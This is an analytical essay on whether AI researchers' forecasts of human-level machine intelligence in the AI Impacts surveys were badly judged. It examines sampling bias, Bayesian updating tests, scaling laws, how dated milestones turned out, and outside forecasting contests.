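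The dispute is mainly about the survey's figures for the risk of human extinction, and part of Grace's best evidence applies only to those figures. People who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median risk as everyone else. A commenter in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the results, calculated that if only 20% of all researchers saw a 10% risk, rather than the 40% found among respondents, worried researchers must have been about three times as likely to reply as the rest. The commenter found that implausible for such a vaguely described survey.

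For a similar calculation with the dates, suppose that the 7.6% who had thought a great deal about the timing of HLMI gave the earliest dates and should not have been in the sample. Removing them would move the median from the 50th percentile of the original answers to about the 54th. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median wait was 20 years and the 85th percentile was 50 years, so a shift of four percentiles would add roughly two years. Even this deliberately unfavourable assumption leaves most of the change unexplained.

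Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 people who replied with 589 who did not. Researchers in industry were only 61% as common among those who replied, and people in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate. Since Asian-educated researchers expect HLMI sooner, a higher response rate in Asia would probably have made the 2023 date slightly earlier. The comparison cannot show whether people who replied held different opinions from those of the same region, age and type of employer who did not, which is the kind of bias critics have in mind.

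The 2022 survey had a lower completion rate, with only 73% of those who started it finishing, so people who quit because they disliked the questions had more effect on its result. This could explain the drop only if people who forecast early dates were more likely to quit. Critics usually worry about the reverse, that sceptics quit. If more sceptics quit in 2022, that would have made the 2022 date too early and hidden part of the drop.

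Portfolio also reports that the 2024 survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. If, as seems likely, these people expect HLMI sooner than academics do, their under-representation makes the recent dates too late and the shortening too small. Nobody can estimate the size of this effect from the surveys, because they reach such researchers only when they publish.

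### How much of the drop remains

The most direct evidence for the 2023 drop doesn't depend on fitted curves. Grace and colleagues compared how long respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing expected to wait for a 50% chance of HLMI in 2022 and 2023. They used Yuen's test, which discards the highest and lowest answers before comparing averages, so a few answers like "10,000 years" can't determine the result. The average wait was 12.5 years shorter in 2023, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years.

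The surveys were fourteen months apart, so a wait 12.5 years shorter means a date about 11 years earlier, with a range of roughly 6 to 16. If a change in the regional mix accounted for another year or two, about ten of the 13 years would remain, and probably no fewer than five. A change in who chose to reply could reduce this further, but only if it happened between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023 and was much stronger than the evidence on participation suggests.

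The same test helps interpret the forecasts for narrower tasks, a third of which had moved later while the HLMI forecast moved earlier. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, seven show a clear shift to a shorter wait and none shows a clear shift to a longer one. The later dates could therefore be noise, so they are weaker evidence than they first seemed that researchers had changed their minds about HLMI while learning nothing about particular abilities.

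There is weaker evidence that the further five-year shortening between 2023 and 2024 reflects a change in researchers' views. AI Impacts used the same six venues for both surveys, and the FAOL forecast again moved in the same direction. But the response rate fell by about a quarter, and Portfolio does not compare the unprocessed answers.

The 2047 date is much less certain than the shift towards it. In October 2023, researchers in effect gave 2040 in one framing of the HLMI question and 2057 in the other. The drop from the previous year still needs explaining, but a forecaster who wants to know what the field believed in 2023 has to choose between dates 17 years apart, even before considering FAOL.

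## Does a large revision show that the earlier forecast was badly judged?

Researchers can move their dates without having judged the earlier ones badly, because good forecasters also change their forecasts when they learn something. The fourth step of the argument, which infers bad judgment from the revision, would therefore fail even if all 13 years of the 2023 drop were a real change of view. A change would count against a forecaster if she could have expected it.

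### What a forecaster should expect to think later

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving within 25 years. Within a year she will find out whether a new kind of AI system works. She thinks it has a 90% chance of working if AGI is coming within 25 years, and a 30% chance if it isn't. Let A stand for AGI arriving in time and E for the system working. Then:

P(A) = P(A and E) + P(A and not E)

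P(A) = P(E) × P(A given E) + P(not E) × P(A given not E)

The right-hand side of the second line is the average of the two forecasts she might make next year, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A rational forecaster's probability today therefore equals the weighted average of her possible future probabilities. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

She expects the system to work with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 54%. If it does, her forecast rises to 0.36 / 0.54, or 67%. If it doesn't, her forecast falls to 0.04 / 0.46, or 9%. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the two revised forecasts still average 40%.

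She is certain to make a large revision, of either 27 or 31 percentage points, yet 40% is the right forecast given what she knows now. A later jump to 67% would not show that she should have been there all along, because there was a 46% chance that she would have ended up at 9%.

In *News or Noise?*, for example, Mankiw and Shapiro studied how the United States revises its early estimates of gross national product. When the first estimate showed no growth over a quarter, the 80% confidence interval for the final figure ran from −2.8% to +2.8% at an annual rate. The revisions were large, but nobody could have forecast them from what was known at the time, so Mankiw and Shapiro concluded that the early estimates had used the available information efficiently.

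The rule applies to probabilities, not to the year in which a forecast reaches 50%. That year can move later simply because time has passed.

The 2023 revision looks smaller when measured as a change in probability. The 2022 curve reached 50% in 2060, while the 2023 curve reached 50% in 2047 and, in Adamczewski's recalculation, 80% in 2110. A straight line between the two 2023 points gives a 56% chance of HLMI by 2060, and the real curve is probably a little higher there because it flattens towards the later date. So the average probability of HLMI by 2060 rose from 50% to perhaps 60%. Evidence only one and a half times as likely if HLMI arrives by 2060 as if it doesn't would justify that increase. Some individuals must have changed their forecasts much more than the average, but a 13-year revision does not require very strong evidence or a badly judged earlier forecast.

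### Comparing movement with what was learned

A forecaster's revisions can still be too large or too small in general. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) devised a test for this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* that doesn't require knowing what evidence she saw or how she should have read it. Someone who changes her mind a lot should, on average, end up correspondingly more certain.

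They measure movement as the squared change in the probability. They measure uncertainty as π(1 − π), where π is the probability. This is the variance of a yes-or-no event, and it is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They prove that a rational forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. In the example, her uncertainty starts at 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, and the two sides match:

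| | System works | System fails | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this outcome | 54% | 46% | – |
| New forecast | 67% | 9% | 40% |
| Movement | 0.071 | 0.098 | 0.083 |
| Fall in uncertainty | 0.018 | 0.161 | 0.083 |

If π is today's probability and π′ is tomorrow's, movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to (2π − 1)(π − π′). This product averages zero because the forecaster already knows the first factor and the second averages zero by the rule above.

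Too much movement in forecasts suggests that people overreact to news or forget what they knew before, while too little suggests that they underreact. In a 2019 manuscript of the article, Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who gave each new signal about three-quarters of its proper weight, and found 27% less movement than the fall in uncertainty implied. They also examined forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events that more than three thousand people made between 2011 and 2014. These forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. It is therefore unsafe to assume that forecasters underreact, and a large revision could in principle mean that the later forecast is the worse one.

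The AI Impacts surveys contain far too little movement for this test. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main version only when total movement is at least 3, and a rise from 50% to 60% contributes 0.01. When a forecast starts at exactly 50%, the factor (2π − 1) is zero, so any revision passes. The test therefore can't detect anything from the surveys' most quoted number, the 50% date, because the forecast for that date is 50% by definition.

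Choosing another event, such as HLMI by 2040, would still give only four points. The flat stretch between 2016 and 2022 is especially hard to fault. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe on one of many remaining days. If he makes none, a rational observer's forecast rises from 50% to 100% in steps so small that the total movement is close to zero. They show that no single series can be rejected for moving too little without some knowledge of how the evidence arrives.

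The test also cannot detect someone who ignores a piece of evidence completely, because her forecasts look just like those of a rational person who never came across it. This matters because Gwern's complaint is that researchers ignored results that should have changed their minds. A researcher who ignored GPT-3 but responded properly to everything else would pass the test.

Failing the test would not settle whether the forecasts were well calibrated either. Augenblick and Rabin describe a person who forgets all earlier evidence and bases each forecast on the latest signal alone. Her forecasts move far too much, but she is perfectly calibrated because she interprets each signal correctly. The argument's fourth step is about calibration, and a forecast's movement is only indirect evidence of that.

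### Does one revision predict the next?

An older test is whether forecasters' past revisions predict their later ones. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, reasoned that they should not if forecasters use all the information they have. A forecaster who raises her probability today and expects to raise it again next month should make both changes today.

Nordhaus applied this to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, successive revisions were positively correlated, so an upward revision tended to be followed by another. Forecasters in these fields adjusted too slowly, for reasons that had nothing to do with AI winters.

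In an earlier study of about 1,200 forecast adjustments made between 1978 and 1982, Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) found that forecasters absorbed news slowly. It is harder to say why. They may have been reluctant to make large, rapid changes because these might look inconsistent, and there were also possible signs that they were moving towards a consensus.

The HLMI forecasts resemble Nordhaus's in that every revision went the same way, with the date moving 1 year earlier, then 13, then 5. But three revisions are too few to show underreaction. They make only two consecutive pairs, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the correlation between one revision and the next has to be either +1 or −1. Here it is −1, because a small revision came before a large one and the large one came before a smaller one. Underreaction would produce a positive correlation. The shared direction is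 also weak evidence, since three tossed coins all land the same way a quarter of the time. The FAOL date moved later once, then earlier twice.

Different people answered each survey, which makes the revisions even harder to interpret. If the 2022 sample included too many people who gave late dates, the change since 2016 would look too small and the drop to 2023 too large. Sampling error of this kind pushes the revisions before and after a survey in opposite directions, so it can hide real underreaction. Forecasts can also appear to underreact when the mix of people publishing at AI conferences changes steadily, because that pushes successive revisions in the same direction.

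Repeated forecasts from the same people would avoid both problems. But the 49 researchers whose 2016 and 2019 forecasts were matched provide only one revision each, and Nordhaus's test needs at least two.

### How an average can lag when its members don't

Even if better data showed that the field's average forecast had moved too slowly, economists have a well-developed reason not to conclude that individual researchers had been stubborn or conformist.

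Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, tested whether revisions in average forecasts predict the errors that remain. If inflation tends to exceed the average forecast even after that forecast has been raised, the forecast was raised too little. They found widespread signs of such insufficient revision among professional forecasters and others, in the United States and abroad. The pattern is consistent with people reasoning well from incomplete or out-of-date information.

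Suppose, as a simplified case, that HLMI will arrive in 2030 and every researcher starts with a forecast of 2060. Each year, each researcher gets a private clue from her own experiments, a colleague's results or trying a new model. The clues are noisy. Some suggest a date far too early and others one far too late, but on average they indicate 2030. Knowing how noisy the clues are, each researcher correctly gives her starting forecast as much weight as two clues.

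After one clue, the average forecast is (2 × 2060 + 2030) / 3, which is 2050. After two clues it is 2045, and after three it is 2042. The average moves earlier with each clue but is still too late. No researcher has made a mistake, because given what each one knows, the next clue is as likely to move her forecast later as earlier, and some forecasts do move later. Only someone who could see everyone's clues at once would know that the noise cancels out and that the answer is close to 2030.

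These dates are close to the ones in the surveys, so such a process could have produced the survey dates, but the match doesn't show that it did. Underreaction in a consensus is therefore not proof that forecasters herded, or even that any individual underreacted.

How well dispersed information explains the lag in AI forecasts depends on how much of the evidence was private. Anyone could try ChatGPT, and if everyone sees the same evidence and weighs it properly, the average forecast adjusts fully at once. The explanation is more plausible for the years before ChatGPT, when a specialist in robotics or computer vision presumably had little reason to study language models closely. But AI Impacts published the field's average forecast in 2017, so a researcher who read the results and treated other people's forecasts as evidence could have corrected some of the lag.

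We can separate these explanations by tracking individual researchers' forecasts over time. If information is dispersed, a researcher's revisions should not predict her later ones, even though revisions to the average forecast do predict later revisions to the average. If she is too attached to her old forecast, or to her colleagues' forecasts, her own revisions should predict her later ones too.

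Even that pattern could arise without any influence from colleagues. In experiments and in data from betting and financial markets, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, 2021). If GPT-3 was strong evidence, many people would probably have underreacted to it on their own.

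### Could researchers have foreseen their own revision?

The survey series cannot settle whether the earlier forecasts were badly judged, so the best case against them has to rest on what individuals could have known about themselves. Joe Carlsmith, who has worked on AI risk for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes that case in *Predictable Updating About AI Risk* (2023). He writes about the probability of an AI catastrophe rather than the date of AGI, but the same reasoning applies.

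Carlsmith noticed that people often become much more worried after using a new AI system. That makes sense if the system surprised them, but if they expected it to be about that good, they should have been worried already. He imagines someone who is 80% sure that a coming model will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%, so her probability now should be 42%. But the impressive model is still an abstraction to her, so she guesses that she would put the chance at only 20% after seeing it, and she reports 18%.

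He thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070, and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then. Together these implied a risk of only about 8% if such systems were built. He soon realised that he would be far more frightened than an 8% risk warranted when faced with such systems, and he more than doubled his estimate. He also recalls that the latest language models startled him, even though his explicit beliefs had led him to expect rapid progress.

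The averaging rule makes his argument precise, because it implies that a forecaster should never give more than a 1/*x* chance to her probability rising *x*-fold. If she were at 5% and thought she would more likely than not reach 10%, her average future forecast would already be above 5%. The limit is severe for small probabilities. If a researcher gave HLMI by 2040 a 1% chance and now gives it 20%, she should have thought such a change at most 5% likely. But the limit hardly constrains the average forecast in the surveys. A rational forecaster could have given a rise from 50% to 60%, a 1.2-fold increase, up to an 83% chance.

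Whether a researcher should have foreseen even this modest change depends on how likely she thought the new systems were. Suppose she gave HLMI by 2060 a 50% chance in 2022, then moved to 60% because of GPT-4. If she had thought a model that good had only a 30% chance of appearing so soon, then to be consistent she would have had to drop to about 46% if it did not appear, which is a reasonable response to a mildly disappointing year. If she had given it an 80% chance, she would have had to drop to 10%. Very few people would have cut their forecast that far because one model came late, so in that case she should have started above 50%.

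A researcher could have judged well and still expected to raise her forecast, but probably not by as much as the revision between the surveys. Carlsmith gives the example of a passenger on a boat who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill her. Her risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream there will be a sign only if there is no waterfall, so she should expect, with 80% confidence, to see no sign and raise her estimate to 10%. Similarly, a researcher who thinks that HLMI by 2060 depends almost entirely on current methods continuing to improve should expect to raise her probability as they do. But a revision this large would require the fourteen months between the surveys to have resolved most of the uncertainty about whether those methods would keep improving, which seems unlikely.

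Carlsmith's argument therefore applies only to researchers who expected a model as capable as GPT-4 and still revised their forecasts a lot when it arrived. Researchers whom GPT-4 surprised may have had poor reasons for expecting less, but the revision alone can't show that.

The argument also assumes that the later reaction was sound. Carlsmith points out that someone with a fear of flying knows she will think a crash more likely once she is on board, but shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance. He generally trusts his later self more, since he will have seen more by then. Researchers in 2023 may also have overreacted, because they were forecasting amid unusual public excitement. The further shortening of forecasts in 2024 is weak evidence that they hadn't, since after an overreaction the predicted date would have tended to move later again.

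A more basic difficulty is that the averaging rule describes someone who has a settled probability and some idea of what would change it. In Carlsmith's example, a person is pressed for the chance that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10^50, then a moment later one in 10^40. By the rule, she should have thought so large a change almost impossible, but she had simply made up both numbers. The framing effects suggest that most survey respondents were also improvising, though to a lesser degree. When an improvised forecast later moves by 13 years, the change may show only that the respondent had not worked the question out, not that she had weighed the evidence badly.

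Carlsmith advises people who find that their old number was wrong to say "oops" and move to the better one, however inconsistent it makes them look. He suspects that the main obstacles are social, namely embarrassment, group loyalty and status. He offers no evidence for this, and the mistake he describes in most detail, his own, was a failure to imagine how he would react to something he already expected.

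## Did the researchers underestimate scaling?

The revisions alone cannot show whether researchers judged badly. Better evidence comes from what they could have known about scaling when they made their forecasts, and from how their forecasts for narrower tasks turned out.

### What could have been known, and when

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They had trained language models ranging from under a thousand parameters to about 1.5 billion and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text. If a model gives the word that actually comes next a probability of *p*, its loss on that word is −ln(*p*), and its score is the average over a large body of text. Given enough training data, the loss fell with size along a simple curve:

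L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters and N₀ is a constant. Multiplying N by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, so the loss falls by about 16% whether the model started with a million parameters or a billion. The loss followed similar curves, called power laws, as training text and computing power increased.

None of this was available to the researchers who answered the first AI Impacts survey in the early summer of 2016. A team at Baidu reported similar regularities only in late 2017. Ignoring the scaling laws therefore cannot explain any error in the 2061 forecast. Zhang and colleagues finished collecting answers two months after Kaplan's paper appeared, and before GPT-3. The summer 2022 survey, which gave 2060, was the first in the series whose respondents could have drawn on both, so its answers are the ones to examine for signs that the field was ignoring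 evidence about scaling.

Researchers could learn less from the curve than it may seem in hindsight. At a loss of 3.0, the model typically gives the right next word a probability of about 5%. With ten times the parameters, the loss would be 2.52 and the probability about 8%. Researchers could not tell from those numbers whether the larger model could write a decent essay.

GPT-3 showed that a model's abilities follow its loss only loosely. OpenAI trained it in several sizes and tested each on arithmetic. The 13-billion-parameter version got two-digit additions right about half the time and three-digit additions less than 10% of the time. The 175-billion version got nearly all the two-digit sums right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. By Kaplan's formula, the larger model's loss should have been only 18% lower. Sums make up a tiny share of ordinary text, so a model can go from getting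 most of them wrong to getting most of them right with hardly any effect on its average loss.

Performance on tasks with many steps can also jump. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake 12% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds 67% of the time. Even someone who could predict the loss exactly would have needed to know how each ability depended on it, and they couldn't measure that for abilities no model yet had.

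### The arguments about scaling in 2020

In his 2020 essay on the scaling hypothesis, Gwern went beyond the loss curve and argued that a model can at first cut its loss by learning spelling and grammar, but after that can improve only by picking up facts, following arguments and keeping track of what the people in a story know. The last small reductions in loss should therefore bring the most valuable abilities.

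He distinguished a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis. On the strong version, a simple design trained at a large enough scale will develop sophisticated behaviour because that is the easiest way to predict well. On the weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, computing power matters but researchers still have to discover the right algorithms. He thought OpenAI was nearly alone in betting on the strong version, and that most experts were ignoring results that were easy to see.

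Sceptics had respectable reasons to doubt scaling at the time. The power law implies steeply diminishing returns, since halving the loss by adding parameters alone would take about 9,000 times as many. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their own trends would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, so at least one had to break down by then. OpenAI warned in its report on GPT-3 that learning by predicting text might eventually reach its limits, or already be reaching them. In August 2020 Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two critics of the approach, published a set of GPT-3's ridiculous mistakes, including a story in which it had someone die from drinking cranberry juice mixed with grape juice.

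By the summer of 2022 those reasons were weaker. That March, DeepMind had reported that developers were training their models on far too little text, and that a model with 70 billion parameters could beat one four times its size if it trained on more text. Improvement therefore took less compute than Kaplan's results had suggested. A well-informed researcher could be fairly confident that the next models would be noticeably better with language, but would still be unsure which abilities would come with that.

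Some survey evidence suggests that many researchers did not notice a change of pace. In 2016, 67% of respondents said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it than in the first. Grace and colleagues report that this share fell to 56% in 2022 and was 60% in 2023, so a smaller share reported an acceleration two years after GPT-3 than four years before it. The question is only a rough guide, because many respondents did not work on language, and someone who had seen equally fast progress throughout their career would report no acceleration.

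Researchers took computing power seriously, at least by 2023. Grace and colleagues asked them to imagine the previous decade with only half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents thought AI progress would have slowed the most if the cost of computing had fallen half as much, and the least if researchers' effort or progress in algorithms had been halved. But their estimates for the five inputs were fairly close, which seems more consistent with Gwern's weak version of the scaling hypothesis than his strong one.

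### How the dated milestones turned out

The 2016 survey is the best source of forecasts to check, because many of the predicted dates have passed. Grace and colleagues asked a random subset of respondents about each of 32 tasks. Only 24 people gave dates for StarCraft and 45 for the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, so the dates are rough.

The table also includes truck driving, from the questions about occupations, and a mathematics task that AI Impacts added later. The 2024 date for the mathematics task comes from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a review of how AI forecasts have fared.

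| Task | Survey | Even odds by | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new Angry Birds levels | 2016 | 2019 | No program had done it by then | Late |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 | Roughly on time |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2016 | 2022 | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019 | Disputed |
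| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | 2022 | No robot had done it by then | Late |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2016 | 2024 | Codex wrote short Python programs in 2021 | About 3 years early |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2016 | 2024 | No general-purpose robot had done it by then | Late |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2016 | 2025 | Agent57 beat human scores on the 57 standard games in 2020 | About 5 years early |
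| Write a good high-school history essay | 2016 | 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it by early 2023 | About 3 years early |
| Drive a truck | 2016 | 2027 | Driverless trucks began commercial runs in Texas in 2025 | Not yet due |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2016 | 2050 | A DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest in 2025; the top student had 90 | About 25 years early |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | OpenAI claimed a solution to one in September 2026 | About 24 years early, if it holds |
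| The same | 2024 | 2054 | The same | About 28 years early, if it holds |

The blogger Scott Alexander made an early attempt at this kind of grading in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay in *03*, Asterisk's 2023 issue on AI. He describes the essay in his post *“Through A Glass Darkly” In Asterisk Magazine* as including a five-year check-in on the 2016 predictions. He judged them generously, concluding that nobody had predicted the AI revolution except the 352 experts surveyed. Their forecast that AI would write school essays by 2026 does look good compared with the common impression that ChatGPT came out of nowhere. But by 2023 few of the milestones had reached their predicted dates, and those that had were mostly about games.

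Later events matched the forecasts less well, mainly because they happened in a different order. In 2016 researchers expected machines to fold laundry about four years before they could write a school essay, and to drive trucks more than twenty years before they could match the best Putnam entrants. The essays came first, and so did the Putnam result, unless driving on a few highway routes counts as truck driving. Researchers had underestimated progress with words and symbols and overestimated progress with physical objects.

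Researchers made a similar guess in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Respondents expected it to take 17 years before a robot could wire a new house, 19 before an AI could research and write a good machine learning paper, and 22 before an AI could prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals. These dates are all still far off, so that order may prove right, but nothing since 2016 had given much reason to expect robots to come first.

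The evidence on robotics is thin, though. Only three of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey required a robot body. Two of them, laundry and LEGO, were not achieved by their forecast dates. For the third, researchers expected a robot to beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets by about 2028.

Researchers' forecasts for games erred in both directions, which makes it harder to attribute all their errors to underestimating scaling. Agent57, a DeepMind system that learned by trial and error, met the Atari milestone two months before OpenAI announced GPT-3 and was unrelated to language models.

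### What counts as meeting a milestone

Many of these results are arguable because the wording allows more than one reading. Grace and colleagues told respondents in 2023 that a task was "feasible" if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. A public demonstration therefore shows only that a task had become feasible by that date, and the lack of one does not show that the task was still infeasible. Perhaps a large laboratory could have mastered Angry Birds by 2019 but did not think it worthwhile. That explanation is less convincing for laundry, since a robot that folded clothes as fast as a shop employee would be worth a great deal of money.

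Other tasks have conditions that turned out to matter in unexpected ways:

- The poker question mentions winning the World Series, a tournament with thousands of entrants, which even the strongest player in the world would usually lose. Pluribus never entered it.
- In a later report, the label of the StarCraft task has the machine playing from video of the screen. AlphaStar received structured data about the game instead, and DeepMind did not show that it could beat the very best players.
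- The Python question says that the system should get only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Codex had trained on vast amounts of public code, which must have included the answer many times over.
- The essay has to earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors. ChatGPT's essays are not copied, but schools now also use software that looks for machine-written text, which the authors of a question from 2016 would hardly have had in mind.

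A strict judge could therefore call several of the early results doubtful, but would find it difficult to do so for all of them. Even on the strictest reading of the essay task, the judge would have to account for how many students hand in ChatGPT's work.

### Dates that moved later

The 2022 survey is the strongest evidence that researchers had missed how quickly AI was improving, because it took place only months before ChatGPT's release. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), respondents expected AI to take years to write a high-school history essay or answer easily searchable questions better than an expert, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

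Researchers' forecasts for narrower tasks had not moved steadily earlier either. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks across the surveys and found that the 2022 and 2023 forecasts were later than in 2016 for 15 of them and earlier for three. The forecasts for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople also moved later, while the one for AI researchers moved earlier.

Some of that delay was unavoidable. AI Impacts asked again about every task from 2016, even those that machines might already have mastered, and the curves it fits to the answers can only produce future dates. The earlier forecasts were 2019 for Angry Birds and 2020 for poker, so any new forecast for either had to be later. The respondents were also right to postpone tasks such as folding laundry, which machines had not mastered on schedule. But they did not foresee how differently language tasks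 would progress.

### Mathematics

The researchers' largest errors were in mathematics, and they were still making them at the end of 2024. AI Impacts had added a question about when an AI could, without human help, solve a problem from a list of long-standing unsolved ones, such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions of which mathematicians have settled only one. In 2023, respondents gave even odds of this happening by 2050. Todd reports that the median forecast in December 2024 was about 2054.

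The mathematics forecast thus moved about four years later, while the HLMI forecast moved five years earlier, to 2042. Taken literally, these forecasts mean that the 2024 respondents expected machines to do every task better than human workers twelve years before machines could solve a famous open problem. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, since human workers rarely solve such problems either, but it is hard to believe that many respondents compared them and still held both views.

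Portfolio notes that AI Impacts did not publish the 2024 results until September 2026. That month, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem is to prove either that smooth solutions always exist in three dimensions or that they can break down.

On 24 October 2026 Todd wrote that nobody had formally validated the result, and that doing so could take several years. The Clay Institute can't award the prize quickly either, because its rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians. Todd also says that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, citing an article in *The Economist* about a further claim by OpenAI. The survey question did not require a Millennium problem, so one of these might satisfy it even if the Navier–Stokes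 proof has a gap. The question rules out any further human input, so whether a solution counts would also depend on how much people helped.

The theorem-proving milestone is even harder to grade. It requires an AI to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself, so solving problems that people have already posed is not enough.

Kaplan's 2020 scaling laws describe what happens when developers enlarge a model that learns to predict text. Todd lists this as one of four sources of recent progress. The others are reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and its developers reward success; giving a model more computing power while it works on an answer; and software that lets it act over many steps. All four use computing power, so these results support a broad version of the scaling hypothesis. They support the 2020 laws less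 directly, and someone who said that year that bigger text predictors would not be enough for research mathematics may have been right.

Believing in scaling did little to prevent the error either. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, yet he gave only a 7% chance to an AI solving a problem of this kind by December 2027. He expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with new ideas. In August 2025 he also forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

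Todd thinks he misread the early scores. Benchmark scores tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, though the smaller rise looks like almost nothing. FrontierMath followed that pattern. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that the best score was 2% until OpenAI's o3 reached 25%, within months of the benchmark's release in November 2024.

### How large the errors were

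A list of forecasts that missed by 3, 5 and 25 years can mislead, because in 2026 a forecast for 2050 can be shown to be too late but not yet too early. The largest misses are therefore bound to be underestimates of progress. A fairer test is the 20 tasks that respondents in 2016 expected AI to achieve within ten years, since those dates have all passed. Ten of the tasks involve language or code, and most of those were arguably achieved on time or early. The tasks that clearly weren't achieved on time are among the other ten.

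It also matters how much probability the researchers had put on early dates. A median of 2050 does not rule out 2025. As a rough check, suppose that each forecast implied the same chance of success every year until the task was done:

| Task and survey | Forecast wait in years | Actual wait in years | Implied chance of success that soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essay, 2016 | 9.6 | 6.5 | 37% |
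| Python, 2016 | 8.2 | 5.2 | 36% |
| All Atari games, 2016 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 26% |
| Putnam, 2016 | 33.8 | 9.4 | 18% |
| Open mathematics problem, 2024 | about 29 | 1.8 | 4% |

None of the misses from 2016 is extraordinary by this measure. Even the Putnam result, which came 25 years before the forecast date, had about a one-in-six chance of coming that early. On the same assumption, there was a 35% chance that machines would still not fold laundry as fast as a shop employee by the end of 2024. A well-calibrated group that made 32 forecasts would expect several misses of this size in both directions.

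The essay, the Python code and the answers to factual questions all came from language models, however, so these surprises are closer to one underestimate than to three. The error was moderate on language and code, where tasks took about two-thirds of the time researchers had expected in 2016. It was much larger on mathematics, where the Putnam result took less than a third of the expected time and the open problem, if the claim holds, took about a sixteenth.

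That 2024 forecast is the hardest to defend, but it was not unusually sceptical. Assuming a constant yearly chance, it implied a 7% chance of success by December 2027, the same as Todd's estimate.

These errors do not directly imply an error about HLMI, because its date depends on the tasks that take longest to automate. A researcher who corrected her 2016 forecasts for what had happened by the summer of 2022 would have moved programming earlier and laundry later, and laundry is one of the tasks HLMI requires.

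## Did forecasters outside machine learning do better?

If machine learning researchers underestimated the pace of AI progress because they feared for their reputations, outside forecasters without that fear should have made smaller errors on the same questions. They should have done about as badly if AI progress is simply hard to predict.

Outsiders also tend to know less about AI. Even if researchers forecast better, professional pressure might still have made their forecasts less accurate, because their extra knowledge could have more than made up for it. If outsiders did better despite knowing less, that would be much stronger evidence that something in the field had distorted its judgement.

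The argument about norms concerns the years before ChatGPT, when saying that AGI might come soon was supposedly embarrassing. Forecasts from 2025 and 2026 therefore can't test the argument directly, but they can show whether people kept underestimating AI after the embarrassment had faded.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for a contest on Hypermind, a platform for professional forecasters. They had to predict the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks, or standard tests, by the end of June in each of the next four years. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, compared the first forecasts with the results:

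| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The winning MATH score came from Minerva, a Google model announced on the day the forecasts closed. The previous best was about 7%, so if the contest had closed a day earlier, the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic.

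But their forecasts for later years were also far too low. They had predicted 21% for June 2023, when the best score was 69.6%. They had predicted 52% for June 2025, but the best score was already 94.8% in January 2025, when the Metaculus forecasting question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) closed.

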